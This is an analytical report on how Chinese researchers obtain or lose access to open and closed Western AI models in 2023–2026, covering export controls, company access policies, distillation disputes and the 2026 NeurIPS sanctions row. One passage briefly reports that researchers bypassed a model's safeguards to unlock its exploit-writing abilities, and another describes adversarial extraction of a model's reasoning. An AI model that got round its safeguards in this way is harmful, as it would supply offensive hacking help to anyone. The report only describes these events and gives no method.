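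Others copied only Llama's design and trained the weights themselves. 01.AI, a start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, used Llama's architecture for Yi-34B, which it released in November 2023. Outside developers complained that the company had renamed two components without giving credit. DeepSeek acknowledged in its January 2024 report on its first language model that the design largely followed Llama's. Copying a design saves months of experiments but none of the computing power for the training run, so these companies already depended much less on Meta than the groups that used its weights.

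Military use alarmed Washington most. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take back copies already downloaded. The model was small and already dated by then. The paper showed that researchers at a military institute could obtain and adapt an American model despite the Entity List and Meta's licence, but not that any unit had used ChatBIT. By August 2026 the concern had shifted, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, was warning about the Chinese military's adoption of Chinese models (CNAS, 2026).

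Llama remained a useful base for a while longer. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models, which it had made by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples generated largely with R1. Four of the six used Alibaba's Qwen and two used Llama, even though good Chinese base models were by then available in most sizes.

### The Western open models of late 2026

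Meta stopped releasing its best weights for a time and then started again. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang and appeared to turn proprietary in pursuit of OpenAI and Anthropic, then reconsidered as the cost of running models rose and business customers wanted more control. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026).

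A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta offers the weights on Hugging Face and three American cloud services under its own licence, with limited commercial terms.

The word "US" in Meta's title excludes the leading Chinese open models from the comparison. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it replaced Anthropic's best public model at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for web-interface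 coding. One leaderboard does not show that Kimi K3 is the best model overall, but Llama's successors no longer set the standard for open models.

Among models small enough for a university group to run, American and Chinese models perform similarly. Raschka reports in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Meta's Muse Glimmer beats Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B in most of Meta's own tests but scores slightly lower on an independent index. For each token of text it processes, Muse Glimmer stores 52 kibibytes of data in memory, compared with 64 for Qwen3.6 and 840 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. A group with one or two graphics cards can therefore work with long documents far more easily using Muse Glimmer or Qwen3.6 than using Gemma.

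A model's size limits who can use it. The table shows how many H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, a laboratory would need just to hold the weights, first at the usual 16 bits per weight and then compressed to 4 bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

| Model | Developer | Weights | H200s at 16 bits | H200s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2.8 trillion | 40 | 10 |
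| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 816 billion | 12 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google (US) | 31 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta (US) | 30 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Alibaba (China) | 27 billion | 1 | 1 |

A server with eight H200s costs more than 6 million yuan and can hold a compressed version of Muse Spark Open, but not Kimi K3. Most Chinese university groups therefore could not run Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese open model of the summer, themselves, even though its download was unrestricted. In practice, they choose among models with around 30 billion weights, and a Western model is one of several good options at that size.

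### What Chinese developers and researchers choose

Evidence on actual use is harder to find than benchmark scores. Jin and colleagues assembled the broadest set of evidence from six sources: Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, activity records from the code-sharing site GitHub, arXiv papers matched to their authors' countries, evidence of which authors work for companies, and the full text of US patents.

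Jin and colleagues counted mentions of five model families in paper titles and abstracts: Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Chinese and American researchers mention the Chinese families at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in both countries mention both Chinese and Western models, with a modest preference for their own side's. The count misses the many papers that name their base model only in the methods section, and a paper that mentions a model may just as easily be comparing against it as depending on it. US patents, by contrast, hardly ever name Qwen or DeepSeek, which Jin and colleagues attribute partly to companies' caution about what they disclose.

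They also tracked forks on GitHub, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts, usually to change it. Developers in both countries adopted the main open models at similar rates just after release. The number of American forks then levelled off sooner, while the number of Chinese forks kept growing, for both Western and Chinese models. So Chinese developers kept using Llama 3 after good domestic models had appeared.

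Chinese researchers use Western open models for ordinary reasons. A group that wants to compare its method with earlier work needs the model that the earlier work used, and a method that succeeds on both Qwen and Llama is more convincing than one that succeeds on Qwen alone. Losing new Western releases would weaken this kind of research. In 2023 it would also have left Chinese researchers without a strong model to build on, but now they would still have one, along with every model file they had already downloaded.

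### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Jin and colleagues also asked whether Chinese developers turned to open models when the US tightened its policy. They chose four dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, the chip controls of 7 October 2022, the tighter controls of 17 October 2023 and the export rules of 2 December 2024. They compared the number of forks per project in the weeks around each date with the number in the last week before it.

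For projects connected with language models, forks that the study associated with China rose by 0.143 per repository-week (one project observed for one week), against 0.012 for those associated with the United States. That is one extra Chinese fork a week for every seven projects, and one extra American fork for every 83. The difference was largest around the measures that directly restricted advanced chips. The study then subtracted the corresponding difference for projects unrelated to language models, to exclude a general rise in Chinese use of GitHub.

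The study's weak point is how it distinguishes Chinese from American developers. It had no data on nationality, so it assigned every fork up to hour 17 of the day to China and every later one to the United States. If these are GitHub's standard timestamps, which use Coordinated Universal Time, the "Chinese" period runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing and also covers the whole European working day and the morning in New York. It lasts 18 hours and the "American" period only six, so a rise spread evenly around the clock would look three times as large for China. The measured ratio is about twelve to one, which the uneven split cannot explain by itself, but some of the developers counted as Chinese were certainly in India or Europe.

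Even a perfect way of locating developers would not show that the controls caused the rise. The controls applied to all of China at once, so there is no unaffected group of Chinese developers for comparison. American developers are a valid substitute only if both countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and other events affected Chinese interest in language models in these years. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four dates, and would have drawn Chinese developers to open models whatever the US government had done that month. The Chinese government had also promoted open source in its five-year plan of 2021, before the chip controls began. In addition, the first of the four dates marks a measure that was mainly a subsidy for American chip factories. Jin and colleagues therefore claim only an association between the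 controls and the growth of open AI in China.

A second result concerns what Chinese researchers study. Jin and colleagues searched AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for six ways of economising on computing power, among them compressing models, fine-tuning only a few weights and running models on phones. For each topic and quarter q they calculated

(China_q − US_q) − (China_2022Q3 − US_2022Q3),

where each term is a count of author contributions to papers. China's lead over the United States grew after the controls of October 2022. However, the formula uses numbers of contributions and not their share of all AI research. A country that publishes more AI papers of every kind will also publish more about efficiency, and Chinese output was growing fast. The result fits a turn towards efficiency without separating it from growth.

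Individual methods are better evidence that scarce chips influenced the research, though the motive is still a matter of inference. When a laboratory trains a model by rewarding good answers, it has to judge whether each answer was better than expected. The older standard method, which OpenAI published in 2017, usually trains a second network of similar size to make that prediction. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i with reward rᵢ gets the score

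Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes answers with high scores more likely. Doing without the second network saves memory and arithmetic. Hugging Face thinks limited computing power probably encouraged such work. It quotes OpenAI's Jerry Tworek as saying that GRPO had greatly accelerated research on training by reward at most American laboratories. DeepSeek had made its papers and weights public, so American laboratories benefited from its work, much as Chinese developers had from Llama.

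### Beijing's second thoughts

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Chinese government was considering export controls on Chinese open models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, compares the possible controls with the short-lived US order on Anthropic's models a month earlier, which also concerned hacking abilities. China's Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

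On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for the world to encourage open source, but in the same speech he demanded security and controllability. Many observers took the speech to mean that China would not restrict open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. Chinese policy has long paired development with security, and Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

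Webster sees strong reasons for Beijing to keep the releases going. The releases win China goodwill, may bring business to its cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also relieve the chip shortage, because a company that can barely serve its users while training its next model gains from letting others run the current one. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for.

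Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy. The strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the state already watches the platforms a dissident would need to reach people. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to end it, though officials evidently did not think DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 posed a threat serious enough to justify stopping their release. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models stay free, the most advanced undergo a security review and the most sensitive stay inside China.

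The draft rules of 16 October 2026 move partly in that direction. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), China would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26 others, a change the Commerce Ministry describes as routine. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting core model technology trained on sensitive national data, and possible restrictions on models that have at least 2 trillion weights or certain leading capabilities. Kimi K3 is above that size. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets by rank instead, so a developer probably could not avoid the rules by keeping a model slightly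 under 2 trillion weights.

The ministry's proposed controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or to foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would still need a licence, though a simplified one, whereas US law requires none for publishing weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. General models increasingly have both abilities, so how officials define these technologies may matter more than the size limit. Meanwhile, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download within a week of the announcement.

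CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights and focuses mainly on the consequences for foreign governments and companies. The consultation ended on 15 November.

Export controls could make some Chinese models harder for Chinese researchers to get, even though they do not forbid domestic use. A public download on ModelScope is hard to confine to one country. If Moonshot needed approval to publish its next large model and did not get it, it could keep the weights to itself or supply them under contract to chosen Chinese partners. A university group without such a contract would have no more access than a foreign one, and it would also lose any improvements that foreign developers would have made and shared. Small models would probably remain unrestricted under the draft, so most academic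 work could continue. The better-equipped groups that study the largest models would suffer, and an American release such as Muse Spark Open could become the strongest model they can download.

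## Closed Western models: who refuses access, and on what authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell only access to them. A researcher in China needs the developer's permission to use one and usually cannot get it. The companies refuse access under their own policies in nearly all cases. The US government imposed its own restriction in June 2026, which lasted 18 days and applied to foreigners of every nationality.

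How much a refusal matters depends on how far the closed models are ahead of those that anyone can download. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one of the better comparisons of hacking ability, from a joint test of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes. In one part, the models had to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run code of their choice, the most serious outcome, on about 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never did.

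In another part, the models had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

A small difference in reliability could produce this gap. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step with probability p would finish with probability p³². It would finish 10% of attempts if p were about 93%, and 65% if p were about 98.7%.

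Real steps vary in difficulty, and ten attempts is a small sample. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. The gap is smaller in some other kinds of work, such as web-interface coding, where Kimi K3 reached the top of a leaderboard.

### What the companies allow

Developers use closed models through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where they may use its API. The list includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts used from anywhere else.

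OpenAI once enforced its restrictions on access from China loosely. In June 2024, many Chinese start-ups were still building products on its API, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah (2024). OpenAI blocked them the following month. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that the company gave no specific reason, and no US rule required the block. The Chinese government had already blocked ChatGPT.

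Google also leaves mainland China and Hong Kong off the list of places where its Gemini API is available, but it refers people in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. Google may be relying on this when it says that its AI products are available in Hong Kong.

The companies differ most over Chinese-owned firms outside China. In September 2025 Anthropic banned any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. The announcement also says the firms could use Claude, Anthropic's model, to improve their own models. Anthropic competes with those firms and lobbies for strong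 export controls.

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's policy has explicitly excluded businesses that are majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations in an unsupported region. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider or reseller.

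OpenAI and Google allow some access that Anthropic forbids. In July 2026 both confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they supplied AI to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the sales were legal, although all three parent companies are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. OpenAI said that it lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its models in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. Google relies on terms of use that forbid distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

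| Where the researcher works | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| University in mainland China | No | Not through the Gemini API | No |
| Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Some companies, with monitoring | Yes | No |
| American university, as a Chinese citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row follows from rules about location and ownership, not nationality, but in practice it is less certain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's November update, some users said they had lost their accounts when they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. These reports do not establish that nationality was the reason, since a visit to an unsupported region can also lead to an identity check. OpenAI warns customers that they may have trouble logging in while traveling in unsupported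 regions, so a doctoral student in California who spends the summer with family in Wuhan may be unable to use ChatGPT there.

Large companies inside China may have had another legal option. According to the aggregator Particle News, Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to established Chinese companies through its Azure cloud, using data centres outside China, including in Singapore. That description does not cover university laboratories. Azure's AI business in China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025.

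None of the companies can enforce its rules completely. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Financial Times* investigation, says that Google considers geographical limits insufficient alone and that Anthropic finds its ban hard to police. Many Chinese researchers have therefore probably used Claude or ChatGPT against the rules, though nobody has a reliable count. A laboratory cannot safely plan its work around such access, because it may lose the account.

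### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before providing its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the order to a warning from another US company. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards and gained full use of the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

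Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide the same day. It said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models. It called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another American developer released new models to a small group of partners first. The government had requested this but had not ordered it.

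Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and Anthropic announced that access would return the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The order changed little for researchers in China, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. It mattered more to Chinese citizens at American universities and companies, who could use the models under Anthropic's terms but would have needed a licence under the order. Instead, they lost access along with their American colleagues.

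### Is using a model an export?

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent companies private "is-informed" letters about semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a military-intelligence provision of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

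Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about such services. But the provision concerns particular countries, and the letter applied equally to users in countries such as Canada. A narrower order requiring a licence only for users in China would have fitted the provision much better, and Anthropic could have obeyed it without switching anything off.

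Both grounds also require that BIS control the item and that the item be exported. The legal definition of technology requires that it be necessary for some product, but the letter did not say what product Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

The claim that an export had taken place was a bigger break with past practice. When someone in Shanghai queries a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's server and the user receives only the answer. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies built their compliance around those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. The AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted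 remote use either.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm authority an agency already claims.

If BIS was right, any American company that sells AI over the internet, not only Anthropic, could need licences for its foreign customers, and perhaps for foreign employees who maintain its systems. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned only with models that can produce dangerous hacking tools.

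Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The order's withdrawal on 30 June probably made the case moot, though courts can still decide a moot case when the government is likely to repeat what it did. Unless a court does so here, BIS can send a similar letter to any developer before a judge has decided whether the first was lawful.

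### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is a standard technique, and developers use it openly on their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained six small models on R1's answers. The dispute is about laboratories that distil someone else's closed model, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid in their terms.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation, saying that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June OpenAI cut off API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported the matter to the US government, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

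In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied the central charge, saying it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It said the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model could have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, because such text is common online, and it explains why a Chinese model might sometimes claim to be ChatGPT. This explanation does not apply to Anthropic's later allegation, which concerns requests sent to Claude.

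The evidence for that allegation is in Anthropic's account records, which outsiders cannot examine. Even if the records are accurate, they would show only who sent the requests and what the requests said, not what a laboratory did with the answers. Staff at an AI company might also use Claude to write code or to compare it with their own model, although those uses would not easily explain a large volume of similar questions aimed at one skill.

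Sixteen million exchanges are 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek used for its six small models. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or 0.16% of a 10-trillion-token training text. That is plenty for improving a model's reasoning or coding through distillation, but far too little to replace the main training run, for which a laboratory still needs chips.

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about suspected distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Separately, since 20 November OpenAI has required services to get its approval if they pass on direct access to its models. These services must also investigate suspected violations.

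On the same day, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a defence in which the company changes how it trains its models, detects organised campaigns and acts against the accounts involved. OpenAI particularly wants to protect the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because a student model can learn more from a worked solution than from a result. In its own tests, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Laboratories can still train on the final answers, which customers continue to receive.

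The US government has done less than the companies to restrict Chinese access to closed models. The June order concerned hacking, BIS has removed its only control on model weights, and its November 2026 rule covers rented chips. The experts the *Financial Times* consulted in July said that export law did not forbid selling advanced AI software, even to the companies on the Defense Department's list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore still rely mainly on their contracts, and a US company can do little to enforce one against a laboratory in Hangzhou except close its accounts.

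### What a researcher loses

Lack of access affects benchmarking most directly. A group in Beijing that invents a new test can run it on every open model it has the hardware for, but not on the closed models that readers most want to see in the results. It can quote the scores American developers publish, but only on the tests those developers chose. Researchers in China are also largely unable to study how closed models behave, for instance when they refuse a request or make up a source. Work that requires looking inside a model is not affected in the same way, because outside researchers in America cannot see the closed weights either.

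A Chinese laboratory that followed the rules would gain little synthetic data (training examples written by a model) from an account with these companies, because they ban customers, including American start-ups, from using outputs to train competing models. It could instead use DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows anyone to train on its outputs, though the examples will be worse in subjects where the closed models have a clear lead.

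Coding help probably matters more day to day, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing and fixing software for their experiments. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are good substitutes for short tasks, and Chinese developers offer their models as a service, so a student does not need a server. If the pattern in the network test holds for ordinary programming, the disadvantage grows with the length of the task. A researcher can leave the best closed model to build and debug an experiment overnight, but has to step in more often with a slightly less reliable one.

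## Conferences and sanctions lists: the NeurIPS dispute of 2026

Researchers in China who cannot open a Claude account can still submit papers to the conferences where American laboratories present their work. In March 2026 the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important of these conferences, announced that they could not accept papers from "sanctioned institutions". They withdrew the rule four days later, more than a month before papers were due. By then Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott, and one of them kept its measures in place after the organisers apologised.

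### What researchers get from a conference

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, while most other scientists publish in journals. Authors send NeurIPS anonymous papers of up to nine pages. Volunteer reviewers assess each paper, and area chairs, who are more senior volunteers, weigh the reviews. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that submissions rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. Reviewing the 2025 submissions took over 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an essay for people who work in AI.

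A researcher who lost access to NeurIPS would miss little information. Authors submit in May and present in December, and many post their papers online long before the conference. Fortune (2023) reported one attendee's view that much of that year's programme was "ancient news".

An accepted paper matters more as a credential. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, ranks conferences A, B or C, and Chinese universities use the ranks in promotions and performance reviews. Companies also recruit at conferences. Fortune described the 2023 NeurIPS meeting as a hiring frenzy, with Chinese technology companies among the recruiters. Huawei has sponsored NeurIPS in the past. At ICML, another leading conference, held in Seoul in July 2026, large Chinese companies courted researchers at exhibition stands and on a cruise boat, according to *ICML 2026现场直击*,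 from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网.

### Why a meeting in Sydney falls under US law

NeurIPS 2026 takes place in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller meetings in Paris and Atlanta. The foundation that runs it is a non-profit registered in California, so US sanctions bind it wherever it acts. In March some researchers suggested moving the foundation abroad. That would free it from the sanctions, but its American reviewers and board members would still have to obey them.

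The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces the SDN list, including its ban on services. OFAC can fine an organisation that did not know it was dealing with a listed party, and the maximum fine is more than $300,000 per violation. Organisers face no fine for turning away an author unnecessarily, so a cautious lawyer will tend to advise excluding more authors than the law requires.

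No court has ruled on whether peer review is a forbidden service, so the law is uncertain. In 1988 Congress amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most of these sanctions, to stop the president from using it to restrict trade in informational materials, such as books and journals. OFAC reads this exemption as covering works that already exist, but not services that help to create or improve them. On that reading, an American may import a finished paper by a blocked organisation, but a reviewer who tells the authors how to repair a proof might be providing a forbidden service.

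OFAC once applied this reasoning to scientific journals. In 2003 it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body that publishes journals and runs conferences, that it needed a licence to edit papers from countries under US embargo. OFAC reversed the ruling in 2004. The Transmitter reports that IEEE journals could then continue reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. According to a summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), OFAC still reserved the right to treat substantial rewriting, or co-writing a paper with a sanctioned party, as a prohibited service.

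The 2004 decision makes it unlikely that ordinary peer review is illegal in general. But it concerned authors who lived in embargoed countries, and it left open what an editor may do for an author whose employer is on the SDN list. A 2024 legal settlement helps a little, because OFAC accepted in it that an organiser who lets sanctioned people speak at a public conference does not necessarily provide them with a service. OFAC attached several conditions, including that no money change hands and that the organiser give no technical assistance. But as *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out, review involves much more back-and-forth than a speech.

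### Huawei and the IEEE in 2019

Chinese researchers had been through a similar dispute seven years earlier, under a different body of law. Soon after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers. Reviewers see manuscripts before publication, and the IEEE was concerned that sending one to Huawei might count as exporting unpublished technology. Huawei employees could still submit papers.

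The CCF and many individual Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE lifted the restriction within days. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, credits the opposition in China for the reversal. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes it to the Commerce Department's confirmation that export controls did not prevent Huawei employees from reviewing. Both probably contributed, since the protests gave the IEEE a reason to act quickly and the department's answer assured it that lifting the restriction was legal. The restriction was almost certainly unnecessary from the start, because the EAR's exemption for published work covered manuscripts sent for review.

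### Four days in March

On 23 March, NeurIPS released the handbook for its 2026 conference. It described peer review, editing and publishing as services that US law forbade the foundation to provide to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions". The handbook linked to OFAC's search tool, which covers the SDN list and several milder Treasury lists, but did not name a particular sanctions list.

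The CCF responded with a statement on 25 March, reported in the newspaper Guangming Daily (詹 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*). The CCF urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do any academic work for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members.

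Some researchers were already withdrawing. Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of Tencent declined senior roles at the conference, Caixin reported. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois refused to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, also refused and called the policy absurd.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, then joined in. On 26 March it accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (translated by Tang, 2026, in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The next day it stopped funding travel to the conference.

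NeurIPS reversed the policy later on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) attributes the mistake to a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, in an explanation that was still on the conference website at the end of November. The link had led to a much broader set of restrictions than the foundation had to follow. The organisers apologised for the alarm, changed the link and rewrote the text to exclude only organisations on the SDN list and people connected with them.

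The correction may have only restored the old rule. Baptista, who covered the reversal for Reuters, writes that NeurIPS had previously barred only SDN-listed entities, but Caixin describes the March handbook as the first to tie submissions explicitly to sanctions. Both accounts can be true if earlier organisers applied the rule but printed it less prominently.

### Which Chinese organisations the rule affected

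Journalists disagreed about which list NeurIPS was using. On 27 March a brief item by the Chinese financial news service Yicai (2026) said the conference had excluded institutions on the Entity List, while Tang's article for the same service named the SDN list. The Star mentioned Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology among institutions under US sanctions. An AI-generated digest on Caixin's page wrongly put Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC on the SDN list.

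Those five companies are on the Treasury's narrower securities list, which has no bearing on academic work. But OFAC's search tool covers that list, so an author who followed the original link and searched for "Huawei" would have found a match. The tool does not cover the Commerce Department's Entity List, so being on that list would not have made a university appear in the results.

| Organisation | Relevant US list | Match in the tool NeurIPS first linked to | Excluded after the correction |
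|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision | Treasury's securities list | Yes | No |
| Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology | Entity List | No | No |
| Integrity Technology Group | SDN list | Yes | Yes |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | SDN list | Yes | Yes |

Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list. Many are traders, shipping companies and suppliers that the Treasury accuses of helping Iran, Russia or North Korea, and few would write machine-learning papers. The list includes none of the Chinese laboratories that build well-known models.

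The corrected rule still doesn't define affiliation. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* excludes anyone whom the organisers reasonably believe "represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that the Treasury blocked in 2020, runs farms, companies and whole towns, and helps to run Shihezi University. A computer scientist there could fall under the rule despite having no obvious part in the conduct that led to the sanctions. Authors must list all their affiliations, including part-time consulting, in their public profiles on the reviewing site, so the organisers would have the information to enforce a broad reading.

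### How far the boycott went

CAST's *Statement* (2026) is narrower than many reports of it and contains two measures. CAST would stop accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026, and would spend the money on Chinese conferences or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. Applicants for CAST's own projects could no longer cite a NeurIPS 2026 paper as one of their main achievements. But CAST said it would still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant national society, such as the CCF, had evaluated it fairly.

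*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* predicts that the second measure will affect promotions, grants and university rankings. This probably overstates its effect. CAST runs a well-regarded programme for young scientists, but most academic research grants in China come from other bodies, chiefly the National Natural Science Foundation. The statement did not bind those bodies or the universities, which set their own promotion criteria.

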